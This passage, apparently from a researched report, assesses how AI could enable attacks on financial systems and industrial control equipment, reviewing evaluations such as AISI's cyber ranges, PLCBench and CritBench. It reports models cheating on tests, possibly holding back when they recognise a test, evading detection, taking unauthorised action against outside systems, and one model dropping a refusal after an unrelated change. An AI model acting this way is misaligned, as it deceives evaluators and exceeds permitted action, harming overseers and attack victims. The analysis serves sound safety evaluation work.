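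For a loss that large, attackers would first have to disable a system that many countries depend on. That's possible, given how many banks share suppliers. Next, the system would have to stay down, or its failure would have to cause lasting harm through bankruptcies and lost confidence. The bank supplier that Kotidis and Schreft studied was offline for days, and its customers found ways around the outage. Finally, businesses would have to be unable to find a substitute for the missing payments.

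Ireland's experience counts against the last assumption. A strike closed the country's main banks for about six months in 1970, and people kept trading by accepting one another's cheques, which the banks processed after they reopened. Modern economies have fewer cheques and more automatic payments, and people are less likely to know whether a stranger can pay. They would cope less well than Ireland did, but the loss would probably not reach trillions of dollars within weeks. A figure of $3.5 trillion is believable only if the attack also causes a financial crisis, so it is not a sound estimate for a payments outage alone.

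### Corrupting records

Lending money to a bank does not solve the problem if the bank cannot tell how much each customer owns. Eisenbach and colleagues call rebuilding those ownership records "unprecedented" in scale. They also estimate that if missing payments turned into permanent losses, the worst-affected 5% of impaired banks would lose at least 37% of their tier-1 capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before a bank fails.

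The attacker needs to understand the bank's own software, which may be decades old, and alter it without anyone noticing. Current AI is good at reading unfamiliar code, so it could help an attacker substantially here. Keeping the false records consistent is harder. When one bank pays another, both banks and the payment system record the payment, so an attacker who changes only one record creates a mismatch that routine checks should find.

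Known attacks have been simpler. The Bangladesh Bank thieves altered the software that displayed payment orders so that staff would not see the false ones. In April 2011, attackers deleted data from many of the servers at Nonghyup, a large South Korean bank, and disrupted its services for days. South Korean prosecutors blamed North Korea. Deletion is easier to recover from than quiet falsification, because the bank knows at once that something is wrong and can restore the data from backups.

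The harm from falsified bank records depends largely on how long they go undetected. Suppose a bank records 10 million transactions a day. If it discovers false entries after one day, it can restore the previous night's copy and recheck 10 million transactions. After 180 days, it has 1.8 billion to recheck, and most of its recent backups contain the same errors. Financial firms take more than half a year on average to identify a breach, according to research that Eisenbach and colleagues cite. However, an intruder who changes balances is easier to notice than one who only reads files, because customers complain. A large bank therefore seems unlikely to miss falsified balances for six months unless the changes are small, in which case they do less harm.

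Many American banks also store a protected copy of customers' accounts each night through an industry scheme called Sheltered Harbor. Eisenbach and colleagues suggest that governments could declare a bank holiday, closing a bank for a few days to give it time to compare its records. The closure would itself interrupt payments.

### Setting off a run or a market crash

A bank run requires only that many customers believe the bank may not be able to pay them. In March 2023, with no hacker involved, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day and asked for another $100 billion the next. An attacker could try to create the same fear by stealing money, publishing stolen documents or spreading false reports.

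Bybit's customers withdrew billions of dollars after the 2025 theft, and the exchange met their requests partly by borrowing ether from other firms. Binance suspended withdrawals instead. Eisenbach and colleagues note that a cyberattack that stops a bank from paying may likewise give customers less reason to rush to withdraw their money, although worried customers may then withdraw from parts of the bank that still work, or from other banks.

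Markets have also reacted directly to a hack. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. American shares lost about $136 billion within minutes, then recovered almost as fast once the agency denied the report. The attackers needed only one password and a one-sentence post. Better AI would have added little to the attack, and the damage was limited by how quickly people could learn the truth.

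Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2024) that AI could make crises more frequent and much faster. The financial system is too complicated for regulators to watch every part, while an attacker needs to find only one weak point, and AI lets the attacker search more of the system. Banks are also giving AI more control over their decisions, and if a few companies supply most of the models, many banks may react to trouble in the same way.

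Their argument rests on a choice that every bank faces in a crisis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank earns 5 by keeping its investments if the others do the same, loses 50 if the others sell first, and gets 0 if it sells immediately. With p as the chance that the others sell, keeping the investments pays only if:

5 × (1 − p) − 50 × p > 0

The bank should sell once it believes p is above about 9%. AI doesn't change this threshold, but it can let every bank decide in minutes, before a central bank has time to reassure them. Danielsson and Uthemann think a crisis that once took days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours. They recommend that authorities develop their own AI and arrange lending that starts automatically.

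Several obstacles and safeguards reduce the danger. An attacker looking for a weak point cannot see most firms' holdings or debts and, as with a grid, cannot rehearse the attack. Someone who wants to profit from a crash must place large bets beforehand, which regulators can trace. Stock exchanges also adapted to fast computer trading long ago. American exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the main index falls by 7% and close for the day if it falls by 20%.

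These objections are strongest for shares. Trading halts don't cover bank deposits or most lending between banks, and an attacker who wants to do harm rather than make money doesn't need to place bets. The argument about speed also applies when there is no attacker, so it is a good reason to prepare central bank lending in advance. It is weaker evidence for a directed autonomous attack, because nobody has shown that an AI can find a weak point in a real market and turn it into a crisis.

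### What financial authorities said in 2026

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the world's largest economies, issued the most prominent warning. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also Governor of the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance ministers in August. The Financial Stability Board (2026) summarised his view that the most immediate concern about frontier AI was its effect on cyber risk. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, and other reporters interpreted this more strongly, as the most immediate concern facing the entire financial system. The letter also discussed inflation, government debt and borrowing to buy shares.

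Hindustan Times' *G20 Warned Of Growing Threat to Financial Stability* reported that Bailey asked financial firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". He also wanted them to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning on empty machines. Both requests fit the evidence from the New York Fed model and the attack on the bank supplier, whether or not the attacker uses AI.

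The evidence about AI itself was more limited. Roland (2026), in *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*, notes that the letter was two pages long. Martin links the letter to tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute in which models took unauthorised action against outside systems. The best-known victim, Hugging Face, is an AI company. These incidents justify concern about banks because they show that models can break into some real networks. But the system-wide estimates assume that an attack stops a bank from making payments for days, and the incidents do not show whether a model could do that.

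The Bank of England, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority and the UK Treasury issued joint guidance in May asking firms to get better at preventing, detecting and containing attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*. The European Central Bank told eurozone banks to present plans for dealing with AI threats by October 31.

Bailey also worried that firms would have to install security patches faster than they could test them. This has begun to happen outside finance, and perhaps within it. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, summarising a Financial Times article, reported that JPMorgan was among several organisations whose systems failed within a week in autumn 2026. American officials blamed rushed software updates for several of the failures, including one that blocked Microsoft email in 70 countries. AI had found flaws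 faster than organisations could safely fix them. Regulators who count every outage as an attack would therefore overestimate the attackers, though a faulty update can also stop a bank's customers from paying their bills.

### How finance compares with the grid

An attacker can do more of the work from a computer when the target is the financial system rather than a grid. They don't have to predict how a turbine will respond or defeat a relay that has no network connection. The attack also takes less coordination than van der Merwe's blackout scenario, because disabling one large bank or one shared supplier could put much of the American banking system under strain within a day.

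Reversing the damage is easier too. A central bank can lend $100 billion in an afternoon. Banks can cancel false payments, exchanges can halt or cancel trades, and two firms that disagree can compare their records. These remedies require a trusted copy of the records and staff with the authority to act on it. Much of the cryptocurrency market lacks such a system, which is one reason thieves prefer it.

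The American economy produces about $82 billion a day. If an attack on payments stopped a tenth of that output, and none of it was made up later, it would take about 12 days to cause $100 billion in damage. A single day of disruption would cause only about $8 billion unless it set off a wider crisis. As with a grid, the hardest task for an attacker is preventing recovery, but in finance much of the recovery also takes place on computers. An AI that could corrupt the backups as well as the records would remove finance's main advantage over the grid.

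## Testing models in simulated attacks on computer networks

A large attack on a grid or a bank would probably start in an ordinary office network. To test whether an AI model can take over such a network, testers give the model a goal inside a practice system and count how often it succeeds. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, publishes many of the most detailed results. Realistic tests take longer to build, so there are fewer of them. In spring 2026, AISI had 95 single puzzles but only two simulated networks.

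### Single puzzles

In capture-the-flag puzzles, the tester plants a flaw for the model to exploit. AISI sorts its puzzles into four levels. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the second level suits an apprentice with one to three years of experience in cybersecurity, and the top level suits an expert with ten or more.

Models have improved quickly on these puzzles. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from the UK's technology ministry (DSIT), puts models' success rate on apprentice-level puzzles at under 9% in 2023 and about 50% in 2025. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level puzzles 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Digital Today reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes 22 seconds to solve a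 puzzle that could take a human expert about 12 hours.

Puzzles are easy to repeat, so they are useful for comparing models. But, as with SWE-bench, a model may have seen public ones during training. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a test called ExploitBench and 39% on a version rebuilt without historical flaws. The new version may also be harder, so memorization may not explain the whole drop.

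A contest called NeuroGrid compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports that about 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%, and the best human-only team beat the best AI team. People supervised the AI agents, so the contest is evidence about how much AI helps human hackers rather than about autonomous attacks. Teams that chose to use an agent may also have been more skilled to begin with.

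Puzzles do not show whether a model can sustain an intrusion that takes many hours. Bengio and colleagues found that earlier models lost track of what they were doing on this kind of task.

### The cyber time horizon

AISI uses its puzzles to calculate a cyber version of METR's time horizon. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* sets the success rate at 80% and allows each attempt only 2.5 million tokens. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

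In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 in a year, and the second by almost 6. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out. The human times are less certain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the puzzles and relied on estimates for the rest.

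Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did far better than the trend. A horizon that started at Sonnet 4.5's level when it was released in September 2025 and doubled every 4.7 months would have reached about 40 minutes by April 2026. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model of its time at cyber tasks, so the trend for the best models would be somewhat higher. But Mythos Preview solved all six of the puzzles that take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 always solved five of them, and it always solved the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

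AISI's longest puzzle takes an expert 12 hours, and these models rarely fail even at that length, so the suite, like METR's, cannot measure them precisely. The token limit keeps scores low enough to compare models. Without it, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The 4.7-month figure is therefore a reasonable description of progress up to February 2026, but the suite gives only a rough minimum for the newest models.

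### Finding flaws in real software

Unlike a puzzle, real software is not guaranteed to contain a flaw to find, and a flaw that a model finds there may be a zero-day. Mythos Preview drew attention for its ability to find zero-days. *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, relays Anthropic's claim that the model can both identify zero-days and turn them into working exploits.

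Outside checks partly support the claim. R&D World's *Defenders have months, not years, to prepare for AI-powered hacking* describes two of them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, reported that Mythos Preview found one confirmed flaw, a minor one, in 178,000 lines of code. He called the launch "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". But the internet company Cloudflare reported that the model combined minor flaws into working attacks across more than fifty of the company's code repositories. In tests by the security company XBOW, the model missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could read the source code, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

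These results don't necessarily conflict. Other AI tools had already searched curl and found more problems than Mythos Preview did, so there was less left to find. A count of discoveries means little unless the tester also reports how much code the model searched and how thoroughly others had searched it before.

False findings are another problem. Grant Bourzikas, Cloudflare's security chief, wrote that a model asked to find bugs will find them "whether the code has any or not". Cloudflare got useful results by running about fifty narrow searches in parallel and having a second model try to disprove each finding. Without a similar set-up, an attacker would waste time on flaws that don't exist.

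Irregular, a company that tests AI models, built a test called FrontierCyber from real phones, databases and networks, with no planted flaws. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) explains that Irregular predicts each challenge's difficulty beforehand and hides markers in the system to detect partial success. For example, a web browser should not be able to see which apps are on a phone, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past the browser's limits.

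Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, based on tests it ran with OpenAI, gives these success rates:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Overall, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, a large improvement over Sol's 34. Astra also found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system that could let an attacker run commands on the server. Both models did better on challenges labeled hard than on those labeled medium, so engineers' difficulty labels are not a reliable guide to what models can solve.

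### "The Last Ones"

A cyber range tests whether a model can combine these skills. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides the attack into 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, including finding passwords, moving between machines and figuring out how unfamiliar programs work.

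*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The table combines some of the paper's results with AISI's later ones.

| Model | Token budget | Average steps (of 32) | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
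| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 100 million | Not stated | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version (May 2026) | 100 million | Not stated | 6 of 10 |

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier count of 2 in 10 for GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, GPT-5.6 Sol performed best by July, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, and both came close to completing the whole attack. The range could no longer show much difference between the best models.

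Counting steps makes a partial attack look more complete than it is. Before Mythos Preview, the best single run finished 22 of the 32 steps (69%). Those steps would have taken a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours that AISI then estimated for the whole range. The remaining ten steps would take an average of 48 minutes each, compared with about 16 minutes for the completed ones.

In April, AISI raised its estimate of the human time for the full range from 14 hours to 20. That is half a doubling, so at 4.7 months per doubling, a time horizon calculated from the range would have risen by about two and a half months' worth of progress without any change in the models.

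One range is also a small sample of the world's networks. *RangeFactory* (2026) partly addresses this by building ranges automatically, and reports 1,148 of them, based on 287 chains of publicly known flaws. Models often got into the first machine and then failed to go further. They did better when given more information about the task, and larger networks took them more effort. These ranges are simpler than AISI's, but there are so many that one unusually easy or hard network has little effect on the result.

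### Budget, tools, runs and safeguards

The same model can get very different scores depending on the test setup. On AISI's ranges, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million increased the steps completed by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. The operator needs more money to get this improvement, but no extra skill. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker model that anyone can download. A government could afford thousands of such runs, so a test with a small budget may badly underestimate what a government could do with the model.

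A model's performance also depends on its tools. AISI generally gives models a simple agent program and standard security software, whereas a serious attacker could build something closer to Cloudflare's system of parallel searches. A tester with only a few days before a model's release may not have time to build such a system.

Many published results also come from too few runs to show whether small differences are real. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and the older one in 3 of 10. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance more than a third of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples. The newer version is still likely to be better, because it also became the first model to complete AISI's industrial range, "Cooling Tower".

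Finally, the tester must decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. Testing with safeguards off measures what the model can do, while testing with them on measures what an ordinary customer could get from it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards. But developers cannot enforce safeguards on models that people run on their own computers. AISI found that the best downloadable models trailed the leading closed ones by four to seven months, so a test with safeguards off is also a rough forecast of what attackers will soon be able to use without safeguards.

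### Hardened networks and active defenders

On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from a harder range called Zero Energy. It simulates a company doing sensitive research, with strong security settings, automatic protection on its machines and no planted route for an attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building it and expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

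GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model on "The Last Ones" in July, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Many headlines cited five hours, which was the time of its fastest run. Its 12 successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%.

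Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though they still had no login details. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' security features because it did not work well in the simulation. The result is strong evidence that these models can take over a well-configured network once they can reach its internal systems, but weak evidence that they could get in from outside.

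Real companies differ from Zero Energy in ways that could help attackers or defenders. Most use cloud services, which the range lacked, and many have forgotten machines and careless users. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. The centre's Peter Haigh cautions in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results do not show that a model could evade "a capable security operations team".

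Zero Energy had no such team. There is little evidence about how models cope with one, but Irregular separately tested their ability to avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although Astra scored 100% on attacking simulated networks and on finding and exploiting flaws. If this holds more widely, models have become much better at breaking in but not at staying hidden. Staying hidden may matter more than breaking in for a grid attack that requires keeping many footholds for months.

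The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton has tested a more active defence, which plants false clues to lead an AI attacker away from real systems. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen* reports that this cut attackers' success by more than 95%. Booz Allen ran the tests itself and sells a product that does this, so the figure needs independent confirmation. An attacker who knew about the false clues might learn to ignore them.

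### How the tests mislead

On a range without defenders, an attack can earn full marks even if it would have set off every alarm in a real company. If each of an intruder's actions had a 2% chance of alerting a security team (an invented figure), the chance of triggering no alert in 100 actions would be only 13%. "The Last Ones" had neither defenders nor a penalty for raising alarms, so its completion rates include runs that a real team might have stopped. Testers could correct for this by publishing how many alerts each successful run would have caused, and when. An alert helps only if someone acts on it before the attack ends, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy was short enough to fit into a single night.

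Giving the model access to the network at the start also raises its score, because it doesn't have to break in first. If a model could enter one company in five and then take over 60% of the networks it entered, it would succeed against 12% of companies. That is a poor rate for an attacker who needs one particular bank, but an attacker who would accept any victim could try 1,000 companies and expect to take over 120. Mathur reports that AISI plans to test its next version of Zero Energy from both inside and outside the network, which would measure the two stages separately.

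Small token budgets and simple tools understate a model's ability. If a model is still making progress when its tokens run out, its score doesn't show the most it can do. This happened with Mythos Preview, which was still making progress on "The Last Ones" when it reached its limit of 100 million tokens.

As in METR's tests, models sometimes cheat, for instance by searching the internet for a puzzle's answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of AISI's test runs, and that AISI may have missed some cases. If 60 of 100 runs succeed but 12 of those succeed through cheating, the model has shown the intended skill in only 48. Cutting off the internet, as AISI did for Zero Energy, prevents the simplest kind of cheating.

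A model that recognises a test might take risks that it would avoid on a real network, or it might refuse or hold back, so the results could be misleading in either direction. AISI has shown that recognition is possible. It put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated test system, and the agent worked out the institute's name despite measures to hide it. Small changes can also affect whether a model cooperates. Cloudflare found that Mythos Preview refused to write an attack on live systems, then agreed to the same request after an unrelated change to its environment.

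Testers can check whether a model is holding back by running the same task in several settings, some of which look less like a test. A large difference in scores suggests that the model is responding to the setting as well as the task. Because a model that holds back may fail at an attack it could complete, a failure is weaker evidence of what the model can do than a success.

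## Testing models on industrial control equipment

AISI's office ranges end when the model has stolen data or taken over a network. To cause a blackout, a model would also have to operate physical equipment, and skill at breaking into office networks may not help much with that.

### Why office skills may not carry over

Many industrial controllers use their manufacturer's own protocol (a set of rules for exchanging messages). Less public text describes these protocols than the few that office systems mostly use, so models have presumably had less chance to learn them. An intruder who gets a request wrong may also learn only that it failed, whereas an office system often gives the reason in its reply.

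Equipment also differs from site to site. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same pump command may be a named item on one controller and a numbered one on another. The security company Forescout faced this problem when its researchers used AI to adapt a known attack from one PLC to another. TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* reports that they succeeded, but only with a lot of expert input and more than $500 in model fees, and that an attempt to go further left the device permanently unusable. Disabling the controller might be enough for a saboteur, but not for an attacker who needed precise control of it.

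A command that the controller accepts may still have no effect. A PLC runs its program in a loop, so it can overwrite an intruder's change moments later. The change also has to last long enough to matter, since a tank that is too full for two seconds does no harm.

Knowledge of industrial equipment may become easier to get. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports the view of the security company Kaspersky that industrial firms are asking public AI models about operational technology (OT) problems, and that attackers will eventually benefit from the knowledge that builds up in those models. If this prediction is right, the gap between attackers' skills with office systems and with industrial systems will narrow.

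### "Cooling Tower"

AISI's industrial range, "Cooling Tower", has seven steps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that the newest models in its comparison, which ran up to February 2026, averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps and never completed more than three. They were still the first models to complete any steps reliably.

In April, Claude Mythos Preview also failed to finish the range, but AISI found that the model got stuck on the IT sections, so the failure showed little about its ability to handle industrial equipment. When a range combines both kinds of network, a model that fails early never reaches the later steps. Testers could avoid this problem by starting some runs inside the plant network.

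A newer version of Mythos Preview completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts in May. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%.

The model can carry out the whole attack, which even one success would have shown. It may still succeed more often than it fails, since the interval extends well above 50%. This version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, but the gap between that and its result on the industrial range could easily be chance, so the industrial range may not have been harder for it. An attacker with unlimited tries would need 3 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success if the success rate were 65%, but about 32 if it were 7%. On a real network, the defenders would probably notice something before the 32nd attempt.

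As in "The Last Ones", AISI gave the model initial access to the network and included no defenders, so its success rate of three in ten is not an estimate of how often it would succeed against a working utility.

### From network access to a physical effect

In PLCBench, which Zhou and colleagues released in August 2026, each run skips the office network and starts with the model already able to reach a programmable logic controller (PLC). A real intruder might need weeks or months to get that far. The PLC is real, but a computer simulates the process it controls. The computer sends sensor readings to the PLC, receives its commands and calculates how the process would respond.

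The model gets the controller's address, a description of the process, live readings and a harmful effect to cause. It has to work out how to communicate with the controller and which values matter. It has 100 actions and one hour to cause the effect, which must last for 30 continuous seconds.

Before testing any models, the researchers left each process alone for an hour to check that it stayed out of the danger zone. They then used a script written with inside knowledge to confirm that the harmful effect was possible. These checks make it unlikely that broken equipment caused the failures.

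Five models each made three attempts at every combination of four commercial controllers and four processes, for a total of 240 runs:

| Stage | Runs that reached it |
|---|---|
| Found the controller's communication service | 191 |
| Read valid data from the controller | 142 |
| Changed any value | 141 |
| Changed a value linked to the process | 137 |
| Kept the process in a warning state for 5 seconds | 115 |
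| Sustained the full effect for 30 seconds | 75 |

The overall success rate was 31.3%. In 98 of the failed runs, the model never read valid data. In another 62, it changed a value linked to the process but did not sustain the effect. Five runs failed between these two stages. Of the 137 runs in which the model changed a value linked to the process, 75 (about 55%) succeeded.

This average combines one strong model with four much weaker ones:

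| Model | Successful runs (of 48) | Combinations with at least one success (of 16) | Combinations with three successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38 | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of the 40 runs (95%) in which it made a change linked to the process. The other four models together succeeded in 37 of 97 such runs (38%). GPT-5.5 had therefore almost solved the physical part of the task, and eight of its ten failures came before it could read any data. The model dates from April 2026, so the best models at the end of the year would probably do better.

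Success at reading data depended heavily on the controller. Models read valid data in 118 of 120 runs on two of the four controllers, but in only 24 of 120 on the other two. Each protocol appeared on one controller, so these results don't show whether the protocol itself caused the failures. But when Zhou and colleagues replaced the four controllers with software versions that shared one protocol, the early failures disappeared, and all 60 runs changed a value linked to the process. Half of those runs then sustained the effect, close to the 55% on real controllers, so that step remained about as hard as before.

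Some physical processes were harder to manipulate than others. When the goal was to overfill a single tank, 25 of the 34 runs that made a relevant change succeeded. The hardest process had four linked tanks, far fewer linked parts than a power grid has. The model had to keep one tank above 85% while holding another between 45% and 60%. Only 11 of the 33 runs that made a relevant change succeeded, because a change to one tank affected the others.

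When the researchers repeated 90 runs with more detailed readings from the process, the number of successes rose from 38 to 57. An intruder who can see the plant's monitoring data is therefore more dangerous than one who can only send commands. Zhou and colleagues recommend that operators keep access to detailed readings separate from permission to change anything.

PLCBench's successes are less alarming than they sound, for several reasons. None of the processes was electrical. The single-tank goal was a level above 85%, while the controller's own protection starts at 90%, so a run could succeed without an overflow. A run still counted as a success even if the process recovered after the 30 seconds. The controllers accepted changes freely, and no operator was there to respond. Zhou and colleagues did not study damage to equipment or effects across a whole plant.

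In one respect, however, the tests were harder than a real attack. Every run started from scratch, but a real attacker who had learned how to use one type of controller could apply that knowledge at every other site that had it.

### Tests on digital substations

A substation connects power lines through transformers and breakers, and a digital substation controls this equipment over a computer network. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tests five models on 81 tasks based on this equipment. In 30 tasks, the model reads configuration files that describe a substation, and in another 30 it analyses recorded network traffic. In the remaining 21, it must interact with a live simulated device, for example by opening a breaker.

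The researchers tested the models with ordinary computer tools and again with special tools for substation protocols. Averaging the scores of the five models gives:

| Type of task | Ordinary tools | Special tools |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration files | 78% | 93% |
| Recorded traffic | 70% | 77% |
| Live device | 41% | 79% |

With ordinary tools, the models were much worse at operating a substation than at reading about one. They often tried to change values that only report the device's state, instead of the ones that control it. With special tools, they operated a substation nearly as well as they read about one. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the best of the five, improved from 60% to 98% on the live tasks.

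How reassuring the 41% is depends on who can build such tools. They need to be written only once, as Russian hackers did for the malware they used near Kyiv in 2016, and can then be reused anywhere that has the same protocol. Newer models might write the tools themselves. GPT-5.1 came out in late 2025, so its score with ordinary tools is already a poor guide to what current models can do.

In CritBench, however, opening a breaker means changing a value in a program. Keppler and colleagues checked that the value had changed, and nothing in the simulation carried current. A model could score 100% without working out which breakers to open or predicting how the rest of the grid would respond.

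### A laboratory copy of a plant

Booz Allen Hamilton tested the path that PLCBench leaves out, from the edge of a network to the controllers. Its laboratory in Virginia simulates a manufacturing plant, with hundreds of IT and OT devices, real controllers and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that AI models achieved all eight of the firm's objectives. One model took a little over 16 minutes to break through the perimeter and begin work in the control zone. In the last test, a model took control of the robotic arm and moved it.

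The models started with the network boundaries but no engineering documents. They also recovered from mistakes. One model changed the wrong copy of an operator's display, detected that the change had no effect, and found the right copy. Bengio and colleagues had reported that earlier models often failed to recover from simple errors, so this is a notable improvement.

Some defences worked for a while. A controller at first refused a stop command, and a local setting kept a motor from starting. Firewalls and security software slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, but the models often found another way. According to Help Net Security, the models mostly used default passwords and the devices' normal functions, as a skilled engineer could. Changing the default passwords would presumably have made a plant harder to attack.

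The rules required a person to approve any physical action. Approving an action doesn't help the AI carry it out, so the test is still evidence about directed autonomous attacks. It shows that an AI can get from a plant's perimeter to moving machinery in at least one laboratory. The success rate is unknown because the press account does not state how many runs failed. The account also omits which models took part, and Booz Allen has a commercial interest because it sells security services.

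### Plans that nobody carried out

The security company Frenos tested planning instead of action. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports that three of its ten models produced successful plans for attacking industrial systems in roughly 90% of attempts. Headlines in October featured this number. The other models did far worse:

| Model | Successful plans |
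|---|---|
| Three best leading commercial models | 89.5% to 92.9% |
| Three other leading commercial models | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign downloadable model | 36.2% |
| Best American downloadable model | 5.2% |

Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot check why three leading models scored below a downloadable one. The three may have been less capable, or they may have refused more often. The difference matters because a refusal shows that a safeguard worked, but not how capable the model is.

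The models made 2,520 attempts at a complete plan, which is a large number of tests, but the definition of success is a bigger concern. According to Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*, Frenos told the models about the target, the access they already had, the actions available and the goal. The models had to put the steps in a workable order, and the researchers checked the plans in simulation. An intruder would first have to learn about the target and work out which actions were possible.

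Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* adds that some plans left out critical steps or assumed access the model did not have. Frenos stressed that the study did not show AI could find targets or carry out attacks without human direction. The company sells protection for industrial systems, so it has a reason to publicise high scores.

The study may still understate what the models can do. Co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that the researchers used a fairly simple set-up and that better tools could have improved the results. Even so, a 90% score for planning doesn't mean a 90% chance of success. In PLCBench, most runs failed even though the models knew the goal and had access to the controller.

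### Attacking a simulated plant in order to defend it

Defenders can use the same abilities. After an attack, they usually receive a written description of it, and someone has to rebuild the attack to check whether new defences would stop it. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, built ALOHA, an AI agent that uses Anthropic's Claude, to do this.

PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) reports that an AI agent took three hours to rebuild an attack of more than 100 steps on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, a task that usually takes weeks. If "weeks" means two working weeks for one person (80 hours), the agent was about 27 times as fast. The usual time is PNNL's own estimate, as nobody timed a human team on the same attack.

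Claude had considerable help. According to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, the researchers had built some of the tools in advance, and a person guided Claude by describing the attack to it. When one tool failed, though, Claude recognised the problem and switched to another known technique. The test was run in summer 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4, an old model compared with those in the other tests here.

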